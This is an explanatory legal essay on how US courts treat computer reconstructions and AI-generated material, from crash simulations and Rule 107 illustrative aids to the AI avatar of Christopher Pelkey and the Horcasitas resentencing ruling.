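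Collisions are harder to reconstruct. The software typically varies the speeds and angles until the virtual vehicles come to rest where the real ones did. More than one combination may fit, so an engineer who reports only the best match, or only the one that suits the client, leaves out alternatives the jury needs to know about.

Finally, a program called a renderer draws the scene from a chosen viewpoint. This step can decide the case. If the question is whether the driver should have seen the cyclist, a view from the driver's seat in even light makes the cyclist easy to spot, even though the real junction may have been dark.

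| What the jury sees | Usual source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the road and kerbs | Laser scan or photographs | Measured |
| Speed before braking | Event data recorder | Measured by the car's own sensors |
| Speed before braking, if there is no recorder | Skid length and friction | Calculated, often with an assumed friction value |
| Path of the vehicles after impact | Physics software | Calculated |
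| Where the cyclist came from | A witness | Testimony |
| Light, clothing, the driver's posture | Photographs, testimony or the artist | Often assumed |

### A car's speed from two frames

If a camera recorded the car, the engineer can calculate its speed from the video, but the answer depends on the timing of the frames. Suppose a security camera records 30 frames a second. The car's front wheel is on one mark in the road in one frame, and on a second mark, 2.5 metres further on, five frames later. Five frames take one-sixth of a second, so the car was travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h.

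Security recorders sometimes drop frames. If one frame went missing between the two marks, six intervals passed and the speed was 45 km/h. If a converter inserted one synthetic frame, only four intervals passed and the speed was 67.5 km/h. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, a one-frame error could make a lawful driver appear to have been speeding.

Frame interpolation can produce a larger error. If software has doubled the video to 60 frames a second, the wheel reaches the second mark ten frames after it reaches the first. An engineer who counts ten frames but still uses the camera's original rate will get 27 km/h, half the correct speed. Using the new rate corrects the arithmetic, but a measurement that begins or ends on a synthetic frame still relies on the software's estimate of where the car was.

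Measuring over a longer stretch of road makes the speed estimate less sensitive to timing errors. Over 15 metres and 30 frames, the same one-frame error changes the result only to about 52 or 56 km/h, but the result is then an average that may hide braking. The engineer should also work from the original file, which often stores a time for each frame, and can check those times by filming an accurate clock with the same camera.

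### Animation and simulation

American courts divide computer reconstructions into animations, which illustrate a witness's account of what happened, and simulations, which apply scientific principles to data to compute what must have happened. A simulation's conclusion therefore comes from the program. In *Clark v. Cantrell* (2000), the South Carolina Supreme Court treated simulations as substantive evidence, meaning evidence offered to prove a fact.

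The leading criminal cases on animation involve shootings. In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), Pennsylvania prosecutors showed jurors an animation of their theory of how Michael Serge had shot his wife. The trial judge told the jury that it was only a demonstration and did not recreate the actual event. The jury convicted Serge of murder, and the state's highest court upheld the use of the animation. In *People v. Duenas* (2012), a prosecution expert showed a California jury four minutes of animation depicting seven shots at a police officer. According to *Admitting AI Art as Demonstrative Evidence*, a note in the *California Law Review*, the state supreme court reasoned that the animation illustrated the expert's opinion, even if it got some details wrong, such as the exact positions of the bullets.

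Courts have good reason to require more of a simulation than of an animation. If an animation shows a car running a red light based on a witness's account, the opponent can challenge the witness's eyesight or honesty, and the animation loses its support if the jury disbelieves the witness. When software calculates that the car was travelling at 73 km/h, the result doesn't rest on a witness's account in this way. The jury can assess only the inputs and the physics, so the proponent must satisfy Rule 702, or the state's *Daubert* or *Frye* test, before the jury hears the result.

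In practice, that test leaves much to cross-examination. In the District of Utah's *Jensen v. Crete Carrier* (2025), a cyclist sued a trucking company, which objected that the cyclist's expert had run simulations with improper assumptions about the truck's weight. The judge questioned the expert without the jury present and found the method reliable. The judge ruled that doubts about the truck's weight affected how much the jury should rely on the simulations, not whether they were admissible. That ruling is reasonable if realistic changes to the assumed weight barely affect the result, but harder to defend if they reverse it, because Rule 702 also requires sufficient facts or data. The short written order does not show which was true. A judge could find out by having the expert rerun the simulation with the lightest and heaviest plausible truck.

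Many exhibits combine calculation with illustration. For example, physics software may compute a truck's path while an artist adds the rain and a driver glancing down at a phone. Even if the calculation passes every test of reliability, it does not support the claim that the driver looked at a phone.

### Federal Rule 107

Before December 2024, the federal rules had no provision for illustrative aids, and judges relied on their general power to control how lawyers present evidence. Rule 107 now lets a judge allow an aid that will "help the trier of fact understand the evidence or argument" unless certain dangers substantially outweigh its usefulness. These are most of the dangers in Rule 403, including undue delay and wasted time. The judge weighs them against how well the aid helps people understand, because the aid itself has no value as proof.

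An aid may go into the jury room only if all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. If it does, the judge must, on request, tell jurors that it is not evidence. Where practicable, the party must enter the aid in the record so that an appeals court can see what the jury saw. *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* warns, in its committee note on the rule, that an aid might look like substantive evidence of a disputed event, a danger that plainly applies to realistic video. The note also lists "computer simulations" as an example of aids. This does not fit well with the courts' older terminology, but how the party uses the exhibit matters more than what it is called.

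The rule doesn't require advance notice. An earlier draft did, but according to minutes from US Courts, the committee removed the requirement after lawyers objected that they make some aids on the spot, and that disclosing aids for opening and closing arguments could reveal their private preparation. Trial judges may still order notice. The lack of notice hardly matters for a whiteboard sketch, but an opponent who first sees a detailed animation on the morning of trial has little chance of finding its crucial assumption.

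In *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) counted at least 18 decisions that addressed the rule in its first ten months. In one, *Heil v. Batie Cattle Co.*, a Nebraska judge refused to exclude an expert's computer images and animations. In another, a New York trade-secrets dispute, the judge said that videos made of software screenshots could be evidence if the party authenticated the screenshots, and could still serve as illustrative aids if it did not. North Dakota has since adopted a matching state rule, effective March 2026, according to North Dakota Courts.

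The Eastern District of Louisiana applied the rule in *Williams v. Tregre* (2025), a suit against a sheriff and a deputy over a disputed use of force. The plaintiffs wanted to play an animation that the defendants said used some facts and left out others. The judge allowed it alongside witness testimony if the plaintiffs laid a foundation and told jurors it was an illustration, not a recreation. They could not play it in their opening statement or have it sent to the jury room. The judge expected cross-examination, and a cautionary instruction if the defendants requested one, to prevent unfair prejudice.

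California courts have treated more than animations as aids. According to *Computer-generated animation & simulations*, a chapter on the state's evidence law, a 2020 appeals decision, *People v. Tran*, approved videos in which an expert had improved the picture quality, corrected the pixel ratios and added coloured arrows to follow individuals. Treating such videos as aids is reasonable when the raw footage is available to support what the arrows point to. The same approach would be a poor basis for admitting a generative upscaler's output, for the reasons that troubled the judge in *Puloka*.

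### Scenes learned from photographs

Engineers have long built three-dimensional models by photogrammetry, in which software finds the same point in several photographs and triangulates its position. Two newer methods adjust a model of the scene to reproduce the photographs as closely as possible.

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, stores a scene in a neural network. The network takes a position in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density, which is how much the material there blocks light. To draw one pixel, software follows a line from the camera into the scene and blends the colours along it. If the first point is red and blocks 60 per cent of the light, and the point behind it is blue and blocks all the rest, the pixel is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue. During training, software compares each pixel with the real photograph and adjusts the network until the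 two match closely. The viewer can then see the scene from positions where no photograph was taken.

Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of soft-edged coloured blobs. Training adjusts each blob's position, orientation, shape and opacity until the rendered views match the photographs. *From 3D Surface Documentation to Visualization in Forensic Practice* (2026), a review of forensic methods, shows a metal fitting that looks sharper, with more realistic reflections, in a splatted model than in a photogrammetric one built from the same images.

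Neither a NeRF nor a splatted model has any information about surfaces that the photographs missed. If an officer photographs a parked van only from the pavement, training cannot correct errors on the side facing the road. A NeRF may fill that side with fog or a smooth guess, while a splatted model may have a hole there or blobs stretched across it. These faults are often visible, but if someone cleans up the model with a generative tool trained on other scenes, the tool will replace them with a neat surface that may lack a dent that is at issue in the case.

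Errors in places that the photographs do show are harder to notice. Training adjusts the model to match the photographs, but a model with the wrong geometry can still match them. For example, a model can reproduce every photograph of a mirror by building a second room behind the wall. *The Role of Initialization in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) compared trained models with laser scans, measuring how many of a model's points lay near a real surface and how much of the real surface the model covered. Models that started from the sparse points of ordinary photogrammetry had inaccurate geometry, and among them, the methods that produced better images from new viewpoints tended to have worse geometry. Starting from dense points greatly improved accuracy. One model put material behind a glass surface, and the laser scan had missed that surface too.

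These research tests do not establish a margin of error in centimetres for a crime scene. Even in robotics, where gripping an object depends on accurate distances, *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (2026) found no widely adopted benchmark for geometric quality. Tests also tend to use favourable conditions. *Impact of Data Capture Methods on 3D Reconstruction with Gaussian Splatting* (2025) used images of a home taken with a high-quality camera on a stabiliser, under controlled lighting. A model assembled from bystanders' phone clips would probably be worse.

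An expert can measure the error in a particular model by placing markers known distances apart before taking the photographs. If two markers stand 5 metres apart and the model puts them 5.10 metres apart, the error there is 2 per cent, although it may be much larger near a window. A careful expert would probably take measurements from the laser scan and use the learned model to let jurors look around the scene.

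### Video generated from a description

Text-to-video models need no photographs of the scene, which makes them attractive to a lawyer whose client took none. Clyde & Co's *Generative AI and Trial Advocacy* (2025) lists OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 among the products that turn a written description into a short video. For the *California Law Review* note, the author asked an image generator for a still picture of a red sedan after a truck had rammed its left side. The model generated every detail the prompt left out, including how far the door caved in, which a juror might well take as a sign of the truck's speed.

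With video, the model also supplies the motion. Cars in a generated clip move the way cars tend to move in the training videos, and the person who typed the prompt may not know what speed that represents, whereas a simulation contains a speed that the opponent can look up and dispute. Such a clip ought to fail Rule 702 at once if it is offered as proof of how a crash happened. It has a better chance as an illustrative aid, for example to show what kind of junction a witness means, but the judge would have to be satisfied that none of the invented details bears on the dispute.

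Rulings on AI-made reconstructions are still scarce. The Eleventh Circuit's *Edwards v. Grubbs* (2026) comes closest, though the AI-made item was only a diagram. An Atlanta police officer had fired a taser at Jerry Blasingame, an unarmed man who was running down an embankment, and Blasingame fell and hit the concrete base of a utility box. The federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the officer. Its opinion includes a diagram of the slope, and a one-sentence footnote discloses that generative AI created it. *Example of a Proper Use of GenAI* (Berman, 2026) treats the diagram as an unchallenged exhibit and approves of it. The footnote doesn't identify who generated the diagram, and the trial took place in August 2022, before such tools were in common use, so the diagram may well be newer than the trial.

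The diagram's title, which Berman reproduces, describes a fall of 23 feet 9 inches at a decline of 30 to 40 degrees. The opinion gives the same figure as the distance from the guardrail to the point of impact, and elsewhere calls it a "drop" of about 24 feet. If the distance runs along the ground, the vertical drop was only about 12 to 15 feet. A separate opinion issued with the court's first decision in March objected to the word "drop" for much the same reason, saying that the man had tumbled down a hill. The court kept the word when it replaced that decision in June. Even if the numbers are all right, a reader could still picture a cliff. A human illustrator could have caused the same confusion, so this is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that a picture can mislead in other ways even when its disclosure is accurate.

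### Virtual reality in a Florida hearing

In December 2024, Judge Andrew Siegel of Broward County, Florida, put on a virtual-reality headset to view a reconstruction. Mughal (2025), in *Virtually Unheard Of*, calls him the first judge to do so in a criminal hearing. By 2016, Bavarian police had already built a virtual-reality model of Auschwitz to check what former guards could have seen from their posts.

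Prosecutors charged the Florida defendant, wedding venue owner Miguel Rodriguez Albisu, with nine counts of aggravated assault for pulling a gun on guests at a reception in March 2023. Albisu claimed self-defence. No jury was present because this was a "stand your ground" hearing, at which a judge decides before trial whether the self-defence claim requires dismissal of the charges. Olmeda reported in *Virtual reality in the courtroom* that the lawyers and the defendant also wore headsets.

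Virtual reality is better suited to questions about what a person could see, such as whether a doorway was visible from the bar, than to questions about fear. Whether a reasonable person would have drawn a gun depends on how close the guests stood and how angry they were. If those facts come from the defendant's account, a judge wearing the headset experiences that account from the defendant's point of view. Trusty (2025), in *Virtual Reality Creating Jury Reality*, objects that this turns judges and jurors into witnesses and is difficult to challenge. One practical difficulty is that each person in a headset chooses where to look, whereas everyone watching an animation on a courtroom screen sees the same images. Unless the software logs where each person looks, neither the opponent nor an appeals court can tell whether the judge noticed the guest who was backing away.

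### Whether disclosure and cross-examination are enough

Judges who admit reconstructions usually rely on two safeguards, disclosure that a computer made the picture and testimony from someone who can answer for it. Courts have long taken this approach. After the 1987 crash of Northwest Flight 255, a federal appeals court approved a six-minute animation of a circuit breaker because the expert could have drawn the same thing by hand while testifying. In *Ladeburg v. Ray* (1993), the Iowa Supreme Court called an expert's computer diagrams "mechanical drawings" and stressed that their maker was available for cross-examination. Stricter rules would also have a drawback. Professional animation is expensive, and the *California Law Review* note points out that generative tools could give poorer litigants what only well-funded ones can now afford.

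The same note nevertheless argues for tighter control of generative images through robust authentication and pre-hearing procedures. Judge Schlegel, in *The Evolution of Demonstrative Evidence*, sees a use for AI video where an event left little physical evidence, but worries that speculative but emotionally powerful scenes could sway jurors. A panel that Thomson Reuters co-hosted thought disclosed AI could improve accident reconstruction only if the methods were transparent and the chain of custody clear. In the related setting of sentencing, an Arizona appeals court held in September 2026 that disclosing to the judge that a video was artificial did not cure its faults, according to Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*.

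The traditional view seems right for conventional animation. If an animator puts the knife in the left hand, the opponent can ask why, and the jury can weigh that choice by whether it rests on a witness, a measurement or a guess. With generated video, nobody chooses most of the details. If the clip shows a pedestrian looking at a phone that the prompt never mentioned, the maker can only reply that the model drew it that way. Telling jurors that the clip is synthetic doesn't let them know which details have support. A judge could require the proponent to tie every detail that matters to testimony or data, and to remove any that lack such support. Many generated clips would fail that test, and a plain diagram would often illustrate the evidence just as well.

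Simulations need a different safeguard, which is giving the opposing party time to examine the working files before trial. In *Perma Research v. Singer* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld a seven-million-dollar judgment that rested partly on a computer simulation, because Singer had not shown that it lacked an adequate basis for cross-examining the expert. Judge Van Graafeiland dissented, objecting that the experts had not examined the product and had derived their results in an "undescribed, hypothetical manner". The majority also would have preferred more precautions before trial. If the opposing party receives the working files a month ahead, it can change the friction value or the truck's weight and show the jury how the speed changes. With only the finished video, it has to rely on the expert to say what those changes would do.

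## AI recreations of dead victims at sentencing

When a family plays an AI avatar of a dead relative as a victim impact statement, the avatar gives a speech that the relative never made. The best-documented example is the video that Christopher Pelkey's relatives played in a Phoenix courtroom on 1 May 2025. Seventeen months later, an Arizona appeals court threw out his killer's sentence because of the video.

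### The Pelkey video

On 13 November 2021, Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, and Gabriel Horcasitas stopped at the same red light in Chandler, near Phoenix. According to Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site, Horcasitas honked because Pelkey had cut in front of him. Pelkey got out, walked towards Horcasitas's car and threw up his hands, and Horcasitas shot him in the chest. Horcasitas claimed self-defence. A first jury found him guilty, but those verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025.

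Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to work out what to say at the sentencing and had the idea of letting her brother speak instead. She wrote the script without AI, so the opinions in it were hers. Her husband Tim and a friend of his, who had experience making humanlike avatars, used software to produce the face, voice and movements. Springfield News-Sun's *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* describes how they copied Pelkey's voice and speech patterns from a video clip. They generated his likeness from a single picture, which they edited to remove his glasses and the logo on his hat, change his outfit and trim his beard.

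"Our goal was to make the judge cry," Wales said of the video, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). She told the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, about it only the night before the hearing. According to Michigan Public (2025), Gattuso hesitated at first because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, but after watching the video she felt the court should see it.

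*AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people had sent the judge written statements and ten spoke in person. The video came last. It opened with the figure on screen introducing itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" using his picture and voice profile. The figure thanked the people who had spoken, then told Horcasitas it was a shame that the two men had met in those circumstances and that in another life they could probably have been friends. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), the figure added, "I believe in forgiveness." The video also included real footage of Pelkey and a picture of how he might have looked in old age.

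The defence did not object. Judge Todd Lang then told the family, "I loved that AI." He called it genuine, said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character he had heard about that day, and remarked that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years.

The 10.5 years Lang imposed was the longest sentence open to him. For manslaughter with a gun, Arizona law sets a minimum of seven years and a default, called the presumptive term, of 10.5. A judge may go higher only on aggravating factors, and the prosecution had alleged none. The defence asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine, according to the appeals court's opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Some early accounts, including one quoted in Simple Justice's *Using AI, Judge Considers Dead Victim Impact (Update)*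 (2025), put the prosecution's request at 9.5. Lang acknowledged from the bench that he was exceeding the State's request.

### What the law lets a victim tell the judge

Judges can consider far more evidence at sentencing than at trial. Guilt is already settled, and the judge has to fit the punishment to the person and the harm, so hearsay, letters from employers and family histories can all be useful. The Supreme Court approved this approach in *Williams v. New York* (1949), but a year earlier, in *Townsend v. Burke*, it had held that a sentence based on materially false assumptions about the defendant's record violates due process. A judge may therefore rely on material that no jury would see, as long as it is reasonably reliable.

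Victim impact statements took longer to be accepted, at least in death-penalty cases. In 1987 the Supreme Court barred them from capital sentencing, reasoning that a defendant's life should not depend on how lovable the victim was or how well the family spoke. It reversed itself in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Pervis Payne had killed a woman and her two-year-old daughter, and the children's grandmother told the jury that the woman's surviving son still cried for his mother. The court held that states may allow such testimony, because the defendant may present almost any sympathetic fact about himself and the jury should know something about the person he killed. Due process forbids only evidence "so unduly prejudicial that it renders the trial fundamentally unfair".

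Most states then allowed a wide range of victim impact evidence. Mind Matters (2025), an opinion site, objects that many now allow almost any emotional appeal for a longer sentence, even though judges and jurors must otherwise put sympathy aside. Before Pelkey, families' most extensive use of video was probably in *People v. Kelly* (2007), a California capital case. The jury watched about 20 minutes of photographs and home movies of a murdered 19-year-old, narrated by her mother and accompanied by Enya's music. The California Supreme Court upheld the death sentence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, although some justices were uneasy about the video.

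Arizona protects victims more strongly than most states. Its constitution gives them a right to be heard at sentencing, and its statutes count the close relatives of a person killed, including siblings, as victims. So Wales did not need anyone's permission to address Lang. Gattuso told the Associated Press that victims may use any digital format, according to The Copper Courier. Under section 13-4426.01 of Arizona's statutes, a victim who speaks at sentencing is not a witness, doesn't have to show the statement to either side in advance, and cannot be cross-examined. The defendant gets only a chance to "explain, support or deny" the statement.

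Those rules, which make sense for a grieving sister describing her own loss, work badly for an avatar. Horcasitas's lawyer first saw the video at the hearing, could not question its author, and had no practical way to dispute what the victim would have thought about his own death.

### *State v. Horcasitas*

Horcasitas appealed the same day. The docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) in the Arizona Court of Appeals shows that the parties spent part of 2025 settling what the record contained, and that three crime victims, listed by their initials, had their own lawyer and filed their own brief. On 30 September 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. No Arizona court had previously ruled on an AI depiction of a victim offered as impact evidence.

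Because the defence had not objected at the hearing, Horcasitas faced a demanding standard. A defendant who does not object at trial gives up review of everything except fundamental error, as the Arizona Court of Appeals (2024) restated in an unrelated case about jury selection. Such an error goes to the foundation of the case or takes away a right essential to the defence, and the defendant normally has to show that it did harm. The rule is meant to make lawyers raise problems while the trial judge can still fix them. Had the defence objected, Lang could have declined to watch the video and asked Wales to read the script.

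The prosecution argued that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, the two had been close, and it agreed with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read aloud at the hearing. The State and the victims also maintained that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos families show, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

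The first part of that argument has some merit, because Wales knew her brother well and his own writing is evidence of his outlook. But both are evidence of his general character, and the video presented a specific decision to forgive the man who had shot him. Pelkey never had the chance to make that decision, and even a forgiving person might have made it immediately, years later or never.

The panel in *Horcasitas* compared the video with the photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision. Rose had murdered a police officer, and the impact evidence included pictures of the officer's children at his graveside. The supreme court thought those pictures came close to being unfairly prejudicial. The panel wrote that "the AI video crossed that line". The photographs had captured a real moment in the children's lives, whereas the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings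 of the victim's sister".

The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a sister's letter about what her brother would have wanted doesn't record a real event either, and judges read such letters all the time. The panel's stronger point is that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief about what Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice. If Wales says, "I think Chris would have forgiven you", the judge knows this is her opinion and can discount it for love or grief. When a likeness of Pelkey says, "I believe in forgiveness", the same opinion is presented as his own statement.

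The panel found the video prejudicial, but its objections were mostly about reliability. The phrase "undue emotional weight", which headlines gave as the reason for the ruling, came from Horcasitas's argument. The focus on reliability was sensible, because a court can say with some confidence whether a person made a statement, but after *Payne* and *Kelly* it is hard to say how much emotion is too much.

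### Why a disclaimer did not help

The video opened with a statement that it was AI, but the panel held that "No disclaimer could cure that error". The panel pointed to a later line in the script where the figure called the video a true representation of who Pelkey was and "not how the courtroom portrayed" him.

The opening announcement, as quoted, covered the picture and the voice but did not mention the most important fact, which was who had written the words. A video could carry a better disclaimer, such as a caption reading "Stacey Wales wrote this speech" that stayed on the screen throughout, and make no claim to be a true representation. The panel's language rules out even such a video, which was not necessary to decide the case.

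Lang's remarks are the best evidence for the broader rule. He was an experienced judge and had heard the announcement, yet he spoke of "his obvious forgiveness", meaning Pelkey's. That could be shorthand, like saying that Hamlet hesitates, but Lang went on to call the forgiveness genuine, and a sentence is supposed to rest on facts. A disclaimer usually corrects the false attribution once, while a first-person script repeats it every time the figure says "I". Long before the ruling, the Irish Times' *The victim delivered a searing impact statement. Just one thing felt off* (2025) made the related point that the video could move people in the courtroom even though none of them was deceived about what it was.

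The panel did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video, which showed things he had actually said and done. The artificially aged portrait is harder to classify. It attributes no words to him, but it doesn't record a real moment either. A cautious family could have a relative show such a portrait and explain that it is a guess at how the victim would have aged.

### How could forgiveness hurt the defendant?

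The avatar offered Horcasitas forgiveness, but the video apparently didn't help him, as Lang gave him 18 months more than the prosecution wanted. Simple Justice criticized Lang for allowing the video but doubted that it had much influence on the sentence.

The panel acknowledged that the record did not show precisely how the video had factored into Lang's decision, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". It concluded that Lang's consideration of the video had prejudiced Horcasitas so much that the sentencing procedure was fundamentally unfair, which is close to the wording of the due-process limit in *Payne*. The panel did not find that Horcasitas would have received a shorter term without the video.

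Horcasitas received the maximum sentence of 10.5 years, so the video cannot have reduced his sentence. It either made no difference or made the sentence longer.

The video could have made the sentence longer by making Pelkey more admirable. A judge who hears a dead man forgive his killer may feel the loss more sharply and punish it more severely, even while praising the mercy. Wales said she wanted to humanise her brother, and she told KYMA (*Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, 2026) that the video had done so. Pelkey's character was also in dispute. Horcasitas said Pelkey had frightened him by getting out and coming towards his car, and a judge can treat a threatening victim as a reason for leniency. The video's line about how the courtroom had portrayed Pelkey directly countered that account. A gentle, bearded figure who says he and the defendant could have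 been friends makes the defendant's fear look less reasonable, without mentioning the sentence.

This could plausibly have harmed the defendant, but nobody has shown that Lang reasoned this way. Ten speakers and dozens of letters had already described Pelkey to him, and he said the avatar agreed with what they had told him. If it only repeated them, the sentence might have been 10.5 years anyway. The step from "it played a role" to "fundamentally unfair" is the weakest in the ruling, especially under a standard that normally requires the defendant to show harm. Lang's praise for the video from the bench does support the panel, because it made it hard to apply appeals courts' usual presumption that a judge, unlike a jury, can put improper material aside. The panel also had less reason to insist on proof that the error changed the result, because a new sentencing hearing is a much smaller burden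 than a new trial.

The harm would have been easier to see if the avatar had been vengeful. The Irish Times asked whether AI ghosts might next demand retribution. Gary Marchant, a law professor on the Arizona Supreme Court's AI committee, thought in 2025 that the value of the Pelkey video outweighed its prejudicial effect, but that other videos could be very prejudicial, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. His approach would have judges weigh each avatar separately, much as they weigh evidence under Rule 403 at trial. But at sentencing the judge who weighs the video is also its audience, and has to watch it to decide whether to ignore it. A rule based on whom the words are attributed to avoids this problem, because the judge only needs to learn that a likeness of the dead person will speak words the person never said.

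### The case for the family

Before sentencing, a defendant has the right to address the judge in his own voice, and he can apologise, explain himself and weep. The person he killed cannot, so relatives speak for the victim. They are often inarticulate with grief, or have only a few minutes to describe someone the judge knows mainly from autopsy photographs. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales described the problem of fitting 37 years of life into a two-hour hearing. She argued that families should have "every opportunity" to do so, and that nobody complains that a film was too powerful.

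Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge who has long campaigned for victims' rights, makes the legal version of this argument in an essay that appears on Libertarian Guide as *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*. Every state and the federal system allow victim impact statements, and in a homicide case the family delivers one in the victim's place. Cassell considers the avatar a useful new way to do this and thinks courts should generally allow it, within reasonable limits set by the trial judge.

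Much about the Pelkey hearing supports that view. The family made the video after the guilty verdict, no jury saw it, and its message was one of mercy. Wales also says that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, and that a soundbite has misrepresented him. However, Bot Mutiny notes that the opinion's excerpt of his remarks refers to the video several times. Wales adds that courts took years, and several landmark cases, to get used to photography.

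The comparison to photography supports her argument less than it seems to. Courts came to trust photographs because a camera records what is in front of it, and no improvement in avatars will make one record what Pelkey thought. The strongest argument is that the victim cannot speak, which is a good reason to let relatives speak at length, with real pictures and recordings. But the avatar did not let Pelkey speak. Wales had already given her own statement, and the video let her give a second one in his voice.

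Wales says that the family respects the ruling and that she is prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." Removing the avatar still matters, even if the words are acceptable when she reads them, because Lang will see that the thoughts are hers and can consider how far a loving sister is likely to be right about what her brother would have said. Nobody could mistake her for him even if she reads the script in the first person, though it would be best to add "I believe he would have said".

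However, the new hearing will not show how much the avatar mattered. Gault reports that Lang, who has already watched the video, will again decide the sentence. If he gives 10.5 years a second time, the avatar may never have affected him, or it may still be affecting him.

### After the ruling, and in other courts

Bot Mutiny's account of 7 October 2026 gives no date for the resentencing and mentions no petition to the Arizona Supreme Court. The State ordinarily has 30 days from an appeals decision to file one. Unless the supreme court takes the case and disagrees, trial judges throughout Arizona must follow the published opinion, so it has far more force than a trial-court ruling such as *Puloka*. Judges in other states may find the opinion persuasive but don't have to follow it.

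Few courts have had to decide whether to allow AI recreations of dead victims at sentencing. Pennsylvania court officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they knew of nothing comparable in their state (*An AI-generated video of a dead victim was used*, 2025). In October 2026, CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* still described the Pelkey video as believed to be a first in US courts. The closest examples come from outside sentencing. In 2022, Dutch police animated a picture of Sedar Soares, a 13-year-old who was shot dead in Rotterdam in 2003, to appeal for witnesses, with his family's consent. In 2024, parents of children killed in American shootings used clones of their children's voices to call members of Congress.

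In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeals court, played a video in which a synthetic young man presented his legal argument. The judges stopped it within seconds, when they learned that the speaker was not real. Unlike in the Pelkey case, the words were the litigant's own and only the face was false. Dewald's mistake was not telling the court that the speaker was synthetic, and doing so would have avoided most of the problem.

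English and Canadian judges would have made less use of the avatar's message. In England, relatives may describe how a death has affected them, but their opinion about the sentence is not relevant. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Nunn* (1996) that a crime deserves the same punishment even when the victim feels entirely merciful, because otherwise two people who did the same thing would serve different terms depending on whom they had hurt. Canada's standard form for impact statements also excludes recommendations about the sentence unless the judge approves. The Criminal Code lets a person speaking for a dead victim bring a photograph of the victim into court if it was taken before the crime.

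## Testing the reliability of AI output

At the Pelkey sentencing, the software supplied a face and a voice for the words of Pelkey's sister, and nobody treated it as a source of information about him. When a prosecutor offers a face-recognition match, or a plaintiff offers a chatbot's estimate of lost profits, they ask the jury to believe a conclusion the program produced. American judges have a test for the reliability of such conclusions when a human expert draws them, but it does not clearly apply when no expert testifies.

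### The gap in Rule 702

Suppose detectives upload a still from a shop's camera to a face-recognition system, which returns the defendant's photograph as the closest match. The prosecutor does not have to call a face-comparison expert, whose opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. The officer who uploaded the still can instead testify, "I ran the picture, and this name came up", which only reports what appeared on a screen.

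In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that a crime victim or an officer could tell the jury that ChatGPT had named the defendant as the culprit, and that no rule of evidence would clearly stop them. Most judges would surely exclude that testimony, probably under Rule 403. But that rule gives individual judges a lot of discretion, and a match from an expensive police system looks far more respectable than a chatbot's answer.

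Some software both copies data and draws conclusions from it. Police use Cellebrite tools to extract the contents of phones. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the rules committee that a plain copy of a phone may not need an expert. But if someone then uses an AI tool to infer relationships from the messages, Owens said, the result is an opinion and needs a different analysis. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, made the same distinction and warned that a judge today could let a lay witness report the software's conclusions about who a suspect's key contacts are without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

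### Why hearsay law does not fill the gap

The hearsay rule does not seem to bar an officer from repeating a program's output, because Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a tack at border agents' GPS coordinates to prove that the agents had arrested a man on the American side of the border. A federal appeals court held that the tack was not hearsay, because the program, rather than a person, had placed it. The judges treated the risk of a malfunction as a matter for authentication. That is sensible for a tack, which anyone can check by entering the coordinates again. It works less well for a face match, because Rule 901(b)(9) requires little proof of accuracy and there is no similar way to look up the right answer.

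Cross-examination, the usual remedy for hearsay, does not work on a program. A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away the robber stood, how dark it was, and whether the witness had already seen the defendant's picture on the news. A face-recognition program may also do badly in poor light, but a lawyer cannot question it about that. A chatbot can respond to questions, but this is no substitute for cross-examination. If a lawyer types in "Why did you pick the defendant?", the chatbot generates a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how it produced the earlier answer. Exposing a program's weaknesses requires an expert to run it many times on cases where the answer is known.

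A human expert who relies on AI is easier to challenge. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help write a report and regretted it in court.

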